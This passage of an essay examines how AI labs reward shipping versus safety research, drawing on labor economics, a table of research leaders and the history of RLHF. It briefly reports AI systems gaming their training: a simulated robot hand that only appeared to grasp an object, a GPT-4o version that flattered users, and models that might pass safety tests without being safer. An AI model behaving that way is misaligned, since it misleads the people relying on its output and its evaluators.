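Rival employers can use a released model and look up who announced it, which gives the people who led it an advantage in getting outside offers. Their own lab may then have to promote them or pay them more to keep them. Safety researchers can get noticed through papers. Menking and colleagues describe how universities judge researchers by their publications, citations and grants, and a lab researcher who publishes builds part of the same record. Researchers whose work stays inside the company don't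 get this benefit, and French-Owen said most of OpenAI's safety work stayed inside.

Outside offers can undo a lab's attempt to reward the two kinds of work equally. In the worked example, suppose the lab gives a reward of 0.6 for each, so the researcher puts 0.4 of effort into each. If offers from rivals add 0.4 to the reward for shipping, effort on shipping rises to 0.93 and effort on safety research falls by about two thirds, to 0.13, even though the lab hasn't changed its criteria.

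Secrecy affects capabilities research too. Labs often keep their best training methods to themselves, so a researcher who invents one may be unable to describe it in a job interview. But rivals can see that the model is good and guess that the people who trained it know something useful. It's harder for them to guess who prevented a problem that never became public.

### Promotion as a contest

A lab can give two people bonuses at once, but it may have only one chief research officer, so people must compete for that position. *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) models this kind of competition as a tournament between two workers. Each decides how much to invest in their skills, and their output depends on both skill and luck. The worker who produces more gets the larger prize, however small the difference in output.

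In this model, workers' effort depends on the gap between prizes and on how much extra effort improves their chance of winning. When luck matters more, effort improves that chance less, so the employer has to offer a bigger gap to get the same effort. Lazear and Rosen used this to explain why a vice-president's salary might triple on the day they are promoted to president. The high salary motivates everyone who still hopes to get the job, even though the new president hasn't suddenly become three times as skilled.

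A contest is useful when output is hard to measure, because the employer only has to judge who did better, not how much each person produced. Lazear and Rosen thought this explained why salespeople often earn commissions while executives compete for promotion. Contests could even help safety researchers, because a lab choosing the leader of an interpretability team only has to compare interpretability researchers with one another.

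The comparison becomes much harder when the post covers all research. Reviewers have to weigh a successful launch against, for example, the discovery of a serious flaw in how a model behaves, and a small error can decide who gets the post. Suppose two candidates are equally good, but the reviewers notice only 90% of what the safety researcher has achieved. If the lab were awarding bonuses in proportion to achievement, the safety researcher would lose a tenth of the bonus, but in a contest for one post, with little luck involved, they would lose nearly every time.

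Junior researchers also learn from who gets promoted. If the last three research leaders all led launches, they may reasonably decide to lead a launch, regardless of the written criteria. Lazear and Rosen don't model this, because their contestants all do the same kind of work and know the rules in advance. They do note that risk-averse workers tend to favour overly cautious strategies, which would be another reason to avoid a long project that might fail.

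### Does the best performer make the best leader?

A promotion puts someone in a new job and rewards them for their work in the old one, and these two purposes can conflict. The "Peter principle", originally a joke about management, is the idea that organisations promote people who are good at their current job even when others would do the next job better.

*Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2019) tested the principle with the records of 38,843 sales workers at 131 American companies between 2005 and 2011, 1,553 of whom became managers in that time. A worker with twice the sales of a comparable colleague had a 32% higher chance of promotion in a given month. Having the best sales in a team helped even more, adding 0.66 percentage points to a monthly chance of promotion that was normally 0.23%.

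They then measured how these people did as managers by comparing each salesperson's sales under different managers, which avoids giving a manager credit for inheriting a good team. Under managers who had sold twice as much before their promotion, each subordinate sold about 6% less. For a typical team of five, the company loses nearly a third of one salesperson's sales.

This comparison could be misleading, because companies may have promoted weaker salespeople only when they showed exceptional promise as managers. The weaker salespeople they passed over might have made terrible managers. Benson and colleagues therefore looked at people who became managers in months when their company was promoting unusually many, and who would probably have missed out otherwise. Among these borderline cases, too, the better salespeople made worse managers. The researchers estimated that choosing people only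 for their potential as managers would have raised the average quality of new managers by 30%.

Salespeople who had worked with more colleagues on their deals tended to become better managers, but the companies did not consistently favor them for promotion. One possible reason is that salespeople could easily fake collaboration by adding each other's names to sales. A lab might have the same problem if it promoted people for, say, the number of safety reviews they took part in.

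Benson and colleagues don't conclude that the companies were making a mistake, since the hope of promotion may have motivated salespeople enough to make up for some bad managers. In line with this, companies gave less weight to sales when managers ran large teams and when commissions already gave people a strong reason to sell.

This is good evidence that employers promote people for visible results even when they could choose better leaders, but much weaker evidence about AI labs. Selling is very different from managing salespeople, whereas someone who has led a big launch has already had to coordinate many researchers and settle arguments about priorities. Shipping may therefore predict good research leadership better than sales predict good sales management. The study also measured how much a manager's team sold, so it isn't evidence about whether leaders go on to fund more of the kind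 of work they know.

### Rising without managing

A dual ladder, which lets a company promote researchers without making them managers, is supposed to solve part of this problem. In principle, it suits a safety researcher who knows one subject deeply and does not want to run a team.

For *The Dual Ladder* (1986), Thomas Allen and Ralph Katz surveyed nearly 1,500 engineers and scientists in nine American organisations to see how well separate promotion ladders for managers and technical experts worked. They asked whether people would rather climb the managerial ladder, climb the technical one, or work on interesting projects regardless of promotion. Many, especially older staff, preferred the interesting projects, so promotion on either ladder was not much of a reward for them.

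Allen and Katz also discussed why the technical ladder often disappoints people. A manager who is promoted gets more staff and more say in what the organisation does, but a technical expert may get little more than a title and a raise. A frontier lab could therefore promote safety researchers on the technical ladder as quickly as everyone else and still leave every decision about compute to managers.

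If safety researchers were more likely than others to prefer interesting projects to promotion, few of them would compete for leadership, and leaders would mostly come from elsewhere. This would be a selection effect rather than a bias in how labs judge them. But it's not known whether safety and capabilities researchers differ in this way. Capabilities researchers also like interesting projects, and Allen and Katz surveyed engineers and scientists decades before frontier labs existed.

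### How well the argument holds up

Managers can recognise good work without measuring its output. Researchers read and argue about each other's results, and they know whom they would ask for help with a difficult problem. OpenAI's engineering managers compare their judgements of staff throughout the year, and a lab that does the same for researchers can promote someone for excellent safety work long before that work has prevented any harm. Since promotion already depends so much on judgement, a model of promotion based on measured output may overstate the problem.

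Relying on managers' judgement also has drawbacks. Benson and colleagues mention that companies may stick to objective measures to avoid favouritism, or the appearance of it, and to discourage employees from lobbying their bosses. Judgement also depends on the manager's expertise. A manager who has spent ten years training models may spot a clever training idea immediately but have trouble telling a deep alignment result from a shallow one.

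Many researchers would do safety research even without a reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly assume that teachers would teach some thinking skills without extra pay. A fairly modest amount of conviction can make up for quite a large bias in the rewards. In the worked example, if the researcher gets personal satisfaction worth 0.3 from each unit of safety research, a reward of 0.5 has the same effect as a reward of 0.8, and safety effort rises from zero to 0.4.

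But an employer may take advantage of this. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Scott Stern asked whether researchers accept lower pay for jobs that let them do more science. He studied biologists finishing postdoctoral work who had several job offers, and compared the offers each person received. Comparing salaries across researchers would be misleading, because the best ones can get both more money and more freedom. The offers with more scientific freedom generally came with lower pay, even when he excluded university jobs.

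If labs treat safety research the same way, they might cut its reward because they expect people to do it anyway. In the example, cutting the reward from 0.5 to 0.2 would cancel out the researcher's personal satisfaction, and safety effort would return to zero. Stern's result also suggests another possible reason for the lower salary limits in xAI's safety advertisements, which is that applicants wanted those jobs enough to take less money. This is only a guess, because Stern studied a taste for science in general, which many capabilities researchers share.

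A researcher's conviction that safety work matters also helps the research more than it helps their career. Someone who turns down a chance to lead a launch because they think their safety project is more important may be making the right choice, but they may still miss the next promotion as a result. A lab could then have a lot of good safety research and hardly any research leaders who had done it.

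Some safety results are easy to measure, such as how often a model helps with dangerous requests or how many known attacks get past a filter. Researchers who improve these figures before a release can show their managers concrete progress, and they may also get some of the credit for the launch. The argument that shipping is easier to reward than safety research largely fails for these researchers.

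But this could create a second multitask problem within safety research. If a lab promotes people for improving its test scores, they will have less reason to look for dangers that the tests miss, and like the teachers, they might neglect that work. A model might also learn to pass the tests without becoming much safer, and the scores alone wouldn't show this.

A lot of capabilities research fails or goes unseen. Most of the model versions that Lambert's team tested for Tülu 3 never reached a user, and many of the projects on Chen and Pachocki's list at OpenAI will presumably fail. The researchers doing this work face slow results, uncertain credit and little outside attention, much as alignment researchers do.

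I'd expect these difficulties to divide quick, visible work from slow, uncertain work more sharply than they divide capabilities from safety.

 

On this view, a researcher exploring an unproven way to train models would have as much trouble getting promoted as an alignment theorist, while a safety researcher who ran the tests for a major release might do well. The anonymous complaint that blue-sky research had become difficult at OpenAI fits this view because it was about original research of any kind.

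When a risky capabilities project succeeds, the next model gets better, and colleagues, customers and competitors all notice. The success of a risky safety project can be harder to see, because the result may be another year in which nothing goes wrong.

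## Who leads research at the main labs, and how did they get there?

People who have worked on big launches hold most of the top research posts, as we would expect if launches are easier to reward than safety research. However, labs filled only about a third of these posts by promotion, and there are too few posts to show whether labs passed over safety researchers.

The table lists posts with authority over all or much of a lab's research. It leaves out chief executives and people who lead a single field, such as safety or interpretability. For each post, it gives the latest known holder as of December 2026 and the date of the most recent evidence that they held it. An asterisk marks a doubtful entry.

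| Post | Holder | Last evidence | Previous holder | Route | Main work beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, chief scientist | Jakub Pachocki | September 2026 | Ilya Sutskever | Promoted | Flagship model |
| OpenAI, chief research officer | Mark Chen | June 2026 | Bob McGrew | Promoted | Flagship model* |
| Anthropic, chief science officer | Jared Kaplan | Undated | Sam McCandlish | Founder | Flagship model* |
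| Anthropic, chief architect | Sam McCandlish | Undated | None (new post) | Founder | Flagship model* |
| Google DeepMind, senior vice president | Koray Kavukcuoglu | August 2026 | Demis Hassabis, as chief executive | Promoted* | Flagship model |
| Alphabet, chief scientist | Demis Hassabis | August 2026 | Jeff Dean, as Google's chief scientist | Founder* | Management |
| Meta, chief AI officer | Alexandr Wang | October 2026 | None (new post) | Acquired* | Management |
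| Meta Superintelligence Labs, chief scientist | Shengjia Zhao* | July 2025 | None (new post) | Hired | Flagship model |
| Meta, vice president of AI research | Dawn Song | June 2026 | Joelle Pineau, until 2025* | Hired | Safety research* |
| xAI, head of research | Unclear | – | Jimmy Ba, who led much of it until February 2026 | – | – |

The route is how each person got the post. Founders helped start the lab. Others count as promoted if they had already worked there for more than a year. Those who got the post within a year of arriving count as acquired if they joined through a deal for their company, and as hired if they didn't.

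The last column gives each person's main work in the three years before they took the post, as far as public accounts show. "Flagship model" means work on the lab's main line of models, including work on one of their abilities. The other possible codes are "other capabilities research", "safety research" and "management", which means running an organisation without leading its technical work. Work that fits "flagship model" and another code about equally well counts as "flagship model".

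Of the nine people coded, three are founders, three were promoted internally, two were hired from outside and one joined through an acquisition. Six had worked mainly on a flagship model, two mainly as managers and one mainly on safety research. Nobody was coded as "other capabilities research", partly because the rule assigns close cases to "flagship model".

### How firm the entries are

The most recent evidence is for Meta's and OpenAI's leaders. Witman (2026), in *A 44-minute call and a memo*, described Wang as Meta's chief AI officer in October. Constantin gave Pachocki's title in September, and a photo caption in Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) gives Chen's as of June. Hale (2026) reported Song's appointment in *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*. It isn't clear whether anyone held Song's title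 between Pineau's departure and Song's arrival.

Zhao's entry is the least certain of those for Meta. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, named him chief scientist of the new lab in July 2025, but many senior people have joined and left Meta since then.

The titles for Anthropic's two posts come from online directories, which are weak evidence. labindex.pages.dev lists McCandlish as chief technology officer, while another directory's profile, *Sam McCandlish*, lists him as chief architect and a former chief technology officer and chief science officer. The second is probably newer, because Anthropic hired Rahul Patil as chief technology officer in October 2025. Kaplan and McCandlish were still among the people who controlled the company in October 2026, so neither had left.

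xAI has no code because it isn't clear who leads its research under Elon Musk. Ba, a co-founder, left in February 2026, the month in which xAI became part of SpaceX.

Several of the codes could reasonably be different. Kaplan's depends on how one classifies Constitutional AI, a method he helped develop at Anthropic for training a model to criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles. It is alignment research, but Anthropic also used it to train Claude, its flagship model, so under the rule he counts as a flagship researcher. Someone who classified him by his published papers from those years might well choose safety instead.

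Song is a computer science professor at Berkeley who made her name in computer security. Her recent papers include tests of how trustworthy language models are and how well AI agents can find and exploit software flaws. That is safety research if the term covers tests for dangerous abilities. But Hale's headline has her describing the next frontier as "economically valuable" agents, and her work could also be classed as ordinary security or agent research. Depending on how these two cases are classified, between zero and two of the nine are safety researchers.

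How to classify their routes is also debatable. Kavukcuoglu joined DeepMind before Google bought it in 2014, so he technically arrived with an acquisition, but he worked there for more than a decade before getting the top post. Hassabis founded DeepMind but not Google. Wang counts as acquired because he joined Meta when it bought a stake in Scale AI, the company he ran, but that stake was only 49%.

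Noam Shazeer, who isn't in the table, would count as acquired at Google and hired at OpenAI, less than two years apart. He had left Google to run the chatbot company Character.AI. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to get him back, along with key colleagues and Character.AI's technology (Haranas, 2026, *OpenAI Hires Google Gemini AI Guru*). He became a co-leader of Gemini, Google's flagship model, and OpenAI hired him in June 2026. According to Long Yue's Chinese-language article for Wallstreetcn, which relied on reporting by The Information, he had led Gemini's pre-training and would work on new model designs at OpenAI.

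### Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen

Pachocki was a champion competitive programmer and earned a doctorate in theoretical computer science before he joined OpenAI in 2017. He led research on OpenAI Five, a system that learned the video game Dota 2 by playing against itself and beat the world champions in 2019. OpenAI never sold the system, but it mattered inside the company because it showed that a fairly simple learning method could achieve very strong results with enough compute.

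Pachocki then led the pre-training of GPT-4. When the model came out in March 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly praised Pachocki's leadership and said the company wouldn't be where it was without it. Pachocki became director of research later that year.

The top post became free for a different reason. In November 2023, OpenAI's board, which included Sutskever, removed Altman. Pachocki resigned in protest within hours and came back when Altman did a few days later. Sutskever left in May 2024, and Pachocki replaced him as chief scientist. When Altman announced the appointment, he cited Pachocki's work on GPT-4 and OpenAI Five. Pachocki's loyalty may also have helped, but outsiders can't tell how much each mattered.

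Sutskever and Pachocki both earned the post of chief scientist through capabilities research. Sutskever turned to safety only after he had the job, and he spent his last year in it co-leading OpenAI's main team for long-term safety. Pachocki, his successor, came straight from working on the company's flagship model.

Chen best fits the claim about shipping. He worked in quantitative trading before he joined OpenAI. There he was first author of the 2021 paper on the original Codex, a model that wrote code, and worked on the image generator DALL-E. He then led the work that let GPT-4 understand images. All three reached users. When McGrew left in September 2024, Altman made Chen senior vice president of research, and six months later Chen became chief research officer.

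Chen's career also shows why it is hard to tell what a promotion rewarded. Each of his projects was original research before it became a product, so a lab that promoted people purely for good ideas might also have chosen him. French-Owen describes OpenAI as a place where leaders rose by having good ideas and then executing them, which fits Chen at least as well as a preference for launches does.

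Each man was a plausible choice because of a successful model, and the post opened because someone else left. Timing therefore matters, since a safety researcher whose best result comes a year after the vacancy has missed it, and a post like chief scientist may not open again for years.

### Koray Kavukcuoglu

Kavukcuoglu took over Google DeepMind in August 2026. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said that in 13 years there Kavukcuoglu had set up DeepMind's deep learning team and led work on the Deep Q-Network, which learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen, and on WaveNet, which generated realistic speech (Hürriyet Daily News, *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind*). By the time he took over, he had become DeepMind's chief technology officer and Google's chief AI architect.

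The achievements Pichai mentioned were research breakthroughs, and the Atari system was never a product. He may have picked them because researchers would respect them, but they suggest that Google wanted a leader who had scientific standing and could also release a model.

Kavukcuoglu also got the job when Google was struggling to release its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the model was months behind its June target. Google had recently lost Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis, to Anthropic, and Dean was leaving to start a company. As chief technology officer and chief AI architect, Kavukcuoglu presumably shared responsibility for the delay.

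So Google may have promoted him for what it needed next, rather than simply to reward a successful launch. His new post covers Gemini's development, frontier research, the Gemini app and the teams that work with outside developers, so one person is now responsible for both the research and the product. Any company that designs the job this way will want someone who knows the flagship model, whatever its promotion criteria on safety.

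The reason the post became free is less clear. Nolan described the change as formalising Hassabis's move from daily management towards long-term strategy and scientific uses of AI. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, reported two competing explanations: Hassabis wanted to spend more time on science, or Google wanted faster releases. His departure is poor evidence about what Google rewards under the first explanation, but much better evidence under the second.

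### Jared Kaplan

Jared Kaplan came to AI late. He earned a doctorate in theoretical physics at Harvard and became a professor at Johns Hopkins in 2012, according to labindex.pages.dev's *Jared Kaplan*. He joined OpenAI in 2019.

A year later, he and McCandlish helped write *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. The team trained language models of many sizes and measured how well each predicted text. The models' error fell along a smooth curve, called a power law, as model size, data or compute grew. When nothing else limited performance, doubling a model's parameters cut the error by about 5%, and this held across models of vastly different sizes.

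This work changed what a research leader could do, though it was neither a product nor safety research. Instead of guessing what it would gain from a model ten times larger, a lab could now train small models and extrapolate from their results before spending the money. Someone who could do this well was very useful to any company planning a big training run.

But Kaplan didn't need it to win a promotion, since he left OpenAI with a group of colleagues and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. The group included Dario Amodei, who had worked on safety early in his career. According to a second directory profile, *Jared Kaplan*, he has also been Anthropic's responsible scaling officer since October 2024, overseeing the safety assessments before each release. He took over that job from McCandlish.

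Kaplan therefore directs Anthropic's science and oversees the assessments of the models it produces. This means someone senior speaks for safety, but he also has to judge models whose success reflects on him. His two roles also make it hard to place him on either side when shipping and safety conflict.

### Hired from elsewhere

Wang had never led the training of a frontier model when Zuckerberg put him in charge of Meta's AI. His company, Scale AI, prepared training data for labs that trained such models. Witman describes how a 44-minute phone call and a memo won Zuckerberg's trust and led to the creation of Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta's chief financial officer warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

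Wang's appointment suggests that Zuckerberg valued energy and a persuasive plan, and perhaps experience building a company quickly. It is some evidence against the idea that only people who ship models reach the top, but it doesn't suggest that safety research would have helped Wang.

Other senior researchers move between labs so often that it is hard to say which company's standards they were selected under. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) reported that Metz joined Meta in August 2026. He had returned to OpenAI from Thinking Machines Lab earlier that year. If labs mostly recruit leaders from one another, one lab's preference for shipping can spread to the rest.

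Launches also seem to affect when people move. Albergotti (2026) wrote in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that Tulloch put off leaving until Meta had launched Muse, its new family of models. He may have stayed only to help his colleagues finish, but waiting also let him leave with a completed launch to show his next employer.

### Where founders keep the top posts

Promotion matters less at a lab whose founders can stay as long as they like. Anthropic has given its founders unusually strong written protection. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before it listed on the stock market, describes a single special share, called Class F, that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the share, which pays no dividends and gives no claim on Anthropic's value.

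Anthropic (2026) set the price of its ordinary shares on 18 November and expected to complete the sale two days later. It was due to issue the founders' share just before completion.

The founders' voting power is far larger than their financial stake. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) put each founder's holding at about 240 million ordinary shares. That makes roughly 1.7 billion for all seven, or about a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave them with about 2% of the company between them. The special share would still carry 50.1% of the vote, and issuing more shares can't dilute that.

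The founders have to use the share as a group, and a majority of them decides how to vote it. That takes four founders when all seven take part. If exactly three remain in the group, two of them can direct a majority of the votes. If most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

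A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of Anthropic's directors, so the founders can't appoint whomever they like. Their votes normally decide only who gets the remaining seats. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that it would be a mistake to add the trust's powers to the founders' votes as though they were shares of one total. The board supervises the executives who run the company, so directors chosen by the trust could in principle remove a founder from an executive post.

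In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects the founders to largely run Anthropic indefinitely, because they and the employees can together overrule the trust. He thinks the trust will take over only once enough founders have left. The trustees, who are not AI researchers, would then choose the directors and, through them, Anthropic's leaders. In October, the trustees were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist.

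Anthropic's founders also hold much of the research power below the chief executive. Besides Kaplan and McCandlish, labindex.pages.dev lists Tom Brown, who was first author on the GPT-3 paper, as chief compute officer, and Chris Olah as head of interpretability. If that is still right, other employees can't reach the top post in science, compute or interpretability until a founder leaves it.

So Anthropic's promotion criteria mostly affect who leads teams. The criteria could favour safety or capabilities for a decade without changing who holds the most senior posts. The preferences of those senior leaders probably have more to do with who left OpenAI to found the company.

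The other labs give founders different kinds of power:

- At Meta, Zuckerberg has extra voting rights, as The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes. He doesn't lead research himself, but he can choose who does, as he did with Wang.
- xAI has lost the co-founder who led much of its research, but Musk still controls the company.
- Larry Page and Sergey Brin control most of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Hassabis has no such control, because he sold DeepMind.
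- OpenAI's founders have no special share like Anthropic's. But Parekh describes how Greg Brockman took over more of the company each time another executive left, until he answered only to Altman.

Founder control could protect safety research or harm it, because it makes founders hard to replace. Founders who care about this research can keep paying for slow work when investors would rather have quick returns, but they would be just as secure if they lost interest in it.

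Promotion may matter more as the labs get older. Pachocki and Kavukcuoglu both rose within their companies before taking over from founders. If Anthropic's founders eventually hand research leadership to others, the people promoted there in the meantime will be the obvious candidates.

### What the count can show

Even a table without a single safety researcher would be weak evidence that labs pass them over, because most researchers don't work on safety. Suppose labs picked their leaders at random from all their researchers. If a fraction *p* of the researchers work on safety, the chance that none of them gets any of *n* posts is

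(1 − *p*)^*n*

Three top research posts at each of five labs would make 15. If 5% of researchers work on safety and nobody treats them unfairly, the chance that none of them holds any of the 15 posts is 0.95^15, or about 46%. If 20% work on safety, the chance falls to about 3.5%, and finding none of them at the top would be quite surprising.

| Share of researchers who work on safety | None in 3 posts | None in 9 posts | None in 15 posts |
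|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 63% | 46% |
| 10% | 73% | 39% | 21% |
| 20% | 51% | 13% | 3.5% |

The table lists nine people, one of whom counts as a safety researcher. Even if a fifth of all researchers worked on safety, nine researchers chosen at random would include at most one safety researcher 44% of the time.

Only three of the nine leaders got the job by promotion, and none of those three had mainly done safety research. With safety researchers at a 20% share, this would happen by chance about half the time. A lab's own promotion system could have chosen the leader only in these three cases, so they provide almost no evidence about whether that system is biased.

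A count this small could also miss a large bias. Suppose a tenth of researchers work on safety, and each is half as likely as other researchers to get a top post. Safety researchers would get none of the 15 posts about 44% of the time, compared with 21% if everyone had the same chance. Finding none would be some evidence of bias, but it would be a common result either way.

The real share is not public for any of the five labs. The best clue for OpenAI comes from former researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, who told Fortune in 2024 that the number of people there working on the long-term safety of very capable AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. Chen said in 2025 that the whole research organisation had roughly 500 people. Dividing 16 and 30 by 500 gives a range of 3% to 6%. This estimate is very rough because the figures come from different years and Kokotajlo counted only one kind of safety work.

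A wider definition of safety research would give a much larger share, since it could include the many people French-Owen saw working on practical risks and everyone who trains models to refuse dangerous requests. But the same definition has to apply to the leaders, and it would raise the number of safety researchers among them too. Kaplan, for example, has done a lot of work on training models to behave well.

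Research leaders should also be compared with the people labs choose from, perhaps a few dozen with long experience, rather than with all researchers. Safety researchers may be rarer or more common in that group. Pachocki and Chen joined OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, so it would be better to compare them with the people who joined around then and stayed than with the company's current staff. If many of the safety researchers who joined around then had left by 2024, there would have been few of them to promote.

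## How far do safety researchers rise, and what happens to those who lead safety?

Safety researchers reach positions of authority, but rarely by rising to the top of the lab where they did their safety work. The most powerful left to found a company. Most others lead safety teams, which gives them staff and a research agenda but little say over the rest of the lab's compute. OpenAI's safety leaders have had the most press coverage, and nearly all of them have lost or left the post within two years. Capabilities leaders and sales executives have also left quickly, so this turnover alone doesn't show that safety is the riskier career.

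### Routes to authority

Dario Amodei, a safety researcher, rose close to the top of OpenAI in its early years. In 2016 he and five colleagues wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a list of practical research problems such as how to stop a system from gaming its reward, and he joined OpenAI that year to work on safety. He became vice president of research and oversaw GPT-2 and GPT-3, then left at the end of 2020 and co-founded Anthropic. By the time he was near the top, he was running OpenAI's biggest capabilities project, and outsiders can't tell which part of his record led to his promotion.

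Safety researchers more commonly rise by leading a safety team. Jan Leike worked on alignment at DeepMind and moved to OpenAI in 2021. In 2023 he and Ilya Sutskever became joint heads of its superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. At Google DeepMind, Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor who had studied how robots can learn what people want, took charge of AI safety and alignment. Rohin Shah, whose doctorate she had helped supervise, led the technical work on the risks of very capable AI.

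Shah, Farquhar and Dragan wrote in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (2024) that their team grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024. They named Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, as its executive sponsor. A safety leader's authority can evidently grow without a change of title, though this team also had a founder's backing. It isn't clear whether Kavukcuoglu's takeover of Google DeepMind changed Dragan's or Shah's position.

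Of the safety researchers discussed here, Mia Glaese has gone furthest into general research management. At DeepMind, she was first author of the 2022 paper on Sparrow, an experimental chatbot that learned to follow rules such as not giving medical advice. At OpenAI, she became a vice president of research and head of alignment, and in July 2026 she also took over all the safety teams. Her career is the closest to a counterexample to the claim that labs don't promote safety researchers.

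Paul Christiano led alignment work on language models at OpenAI until 2021. In September 2026, he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. The foundation called him "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate". The seat gives him authority from outside management, so he can question the company's executives but doesn't allocate chips among teams.

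### Human feedback, the safety work that shipped

Amodei, Leike, Glaese and Christiano all worked on learning from human feedback, a technique that started as safety research and became part of how labs make their products.

Programmers often can't write a rule that rewards exactly what they want. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues instead asked people to watch two short clips of a system's behaviour and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict these choices by giving each clip a score. The system then learned to behave in ways that scored well, while people went on comparing new clips to keep the reward model accurate.

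If the reward model gives clip A a total score of *R*ᴬ and clip B a total of *R*ᴮ, its predicted chance that the person prefers A is

*e*^*R*ᴬ / (*e*^*R*ᴬ + *e*^*R*ᴮ)

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour.

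Five years later, OpenAI applied the method to language models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first trained GPT-3 on answers that people had written. They then had people rank the model's own answers, trained a reward model on the rankings, and trained the language model to score well on the reward model. On requests like those from OpenAI's customers, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

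This was a safety result, because the model did more of what people intended. It was also worth a lot of money, because a much smaller model costs much less to run. OpenAI used a closely related method for ChatGPT, released in November 2022. Shipping and safety research helped each other here, so the multitask problem didn't arise.

### Was it good safety work?

Christiano defended research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He still thought he had been right to work on it between 2017 and 2020. He argued that researchers needed a basic method that worked before they could make much progress on harder problems, such as supervising a model when people can no longer judge its answers. Many proposed solutions to those problems build on human feedback, for example by having AI systems help the person who compares the answers.

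Christiano warned against treating every improvement to the technique as progress on alignment. The distinction matters for promotions because a researcher who tunes a chatbot to be more pleasant might have "alignment" in their job title and look like a successful safety researcher without having worked on any of the problems that worried Christiano.

The main objection is that the technique sped up the race to build more capable AI. Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the labs, argues in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* that alignment methods help companies turn general models into products, and that a reputation for safety helps them recruit idealistic researchers. Christiano replied to the first point that human feedback had added little to the labs' income by then. He argued that training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would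 have adopted human feedback before long anyway. He also thought that holding it back might have led people to underestimate what models could do, making a later jump more sudden.

Christiano judged his own work only two months after ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT's success makes it harder to believe that the technique mattered little commercially, but doesn't refute his argument that somebody else would have used it soon, which can't be tested directly.

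Another objection is that human feedback may hide problems instead of solving them, because a model learns to do what people approve of, and people make mistakes. In an early example that OpenAI reported in 2017, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be grasping it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and later said that giving weight to their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Christiano knew about this weakness and saw it as a reason to do the harder research next.

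One commenter who replied to Ellen thought that concerned people should take jobs in labs, even capabilities jobs, since someone less concerned would otherwise fill them. Colleagues can easily dismiss a warning from the safety department, because raising concerns is its job, but would find it harder to dismiss one from someone who builds the models. If so, a safety researcher who moves into general research management might do more for safety than one who stays to run a safety team, although the move also makes them responsible for delivering a product.

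### Do safety researchers rise mainly when their work ships?

Amodei and Glaese both worked on human feedback and became leaders, but their careers only weakly suggest that safety researchers rise, because they were picked for their success and many others who worked on human feedback never became leaders. A better test is to choose a group of researchers by what they wrote and see what became of all of them.

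Six people wrote the 2017 paper on human preferences. Legg had already co-founded DeepMind. Amodei and Tom Brown went on to co-found Anthropic, Leike led the superalignment team, and Christiano founded a research organisation and now sits on the foundation's board. Miljan Martic is the only one who hasn't become a prominent leader. This record fits the idea that useful safety work leads to power.

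*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is a good comparison because it listed problems and contained nothing a company could ship. Amodei and Christiano co-wrote both papers. Its other authors were Chris Olah, who co-founded Anthropic; John Schulman, who had already co-founded OpenAI; Jacob Steinhardt, who became a Berkeley professor and co-founded the evaluation company Transluce; and Dan Mané, who left the field. This group did about as well as the group that wrote the other paper.

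So the people who came early to AI safety often did well whether or not their work became a product. But both groups of authors are tiny, and the papers are famous partly because of what their authors did later. Few of them got their authority through a promotion committee. Shipping products might matter much more for someone who joins a lab of several thousand people today.

The careers of Shah and Dragan also show that a safety researcher can lead a team without having built a product. The two who gained authority over research in general, Amodei at OpenAI and then Glaese, had both worked on methods that made models more useful. If shipping is a requirement, it may apply only at that higher level.

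### OpenAI's safety leaders since 2023

OpenAI has reorganised its safety work so often that the changes are easiest to follow in order:

- July 2023: OpenAI set up the superalignment team under Leike and Sutskever and promised it a fifth of the compute the company had secured.
- October 2023: Aleksander Madry, an MIT professor, became head of preparedness, whose team tested models for catastrophic risks.
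- April 2024: OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning and had spent time on the safety team. The Information reported that the company accused them of leaking information.
- May 2024: Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team.
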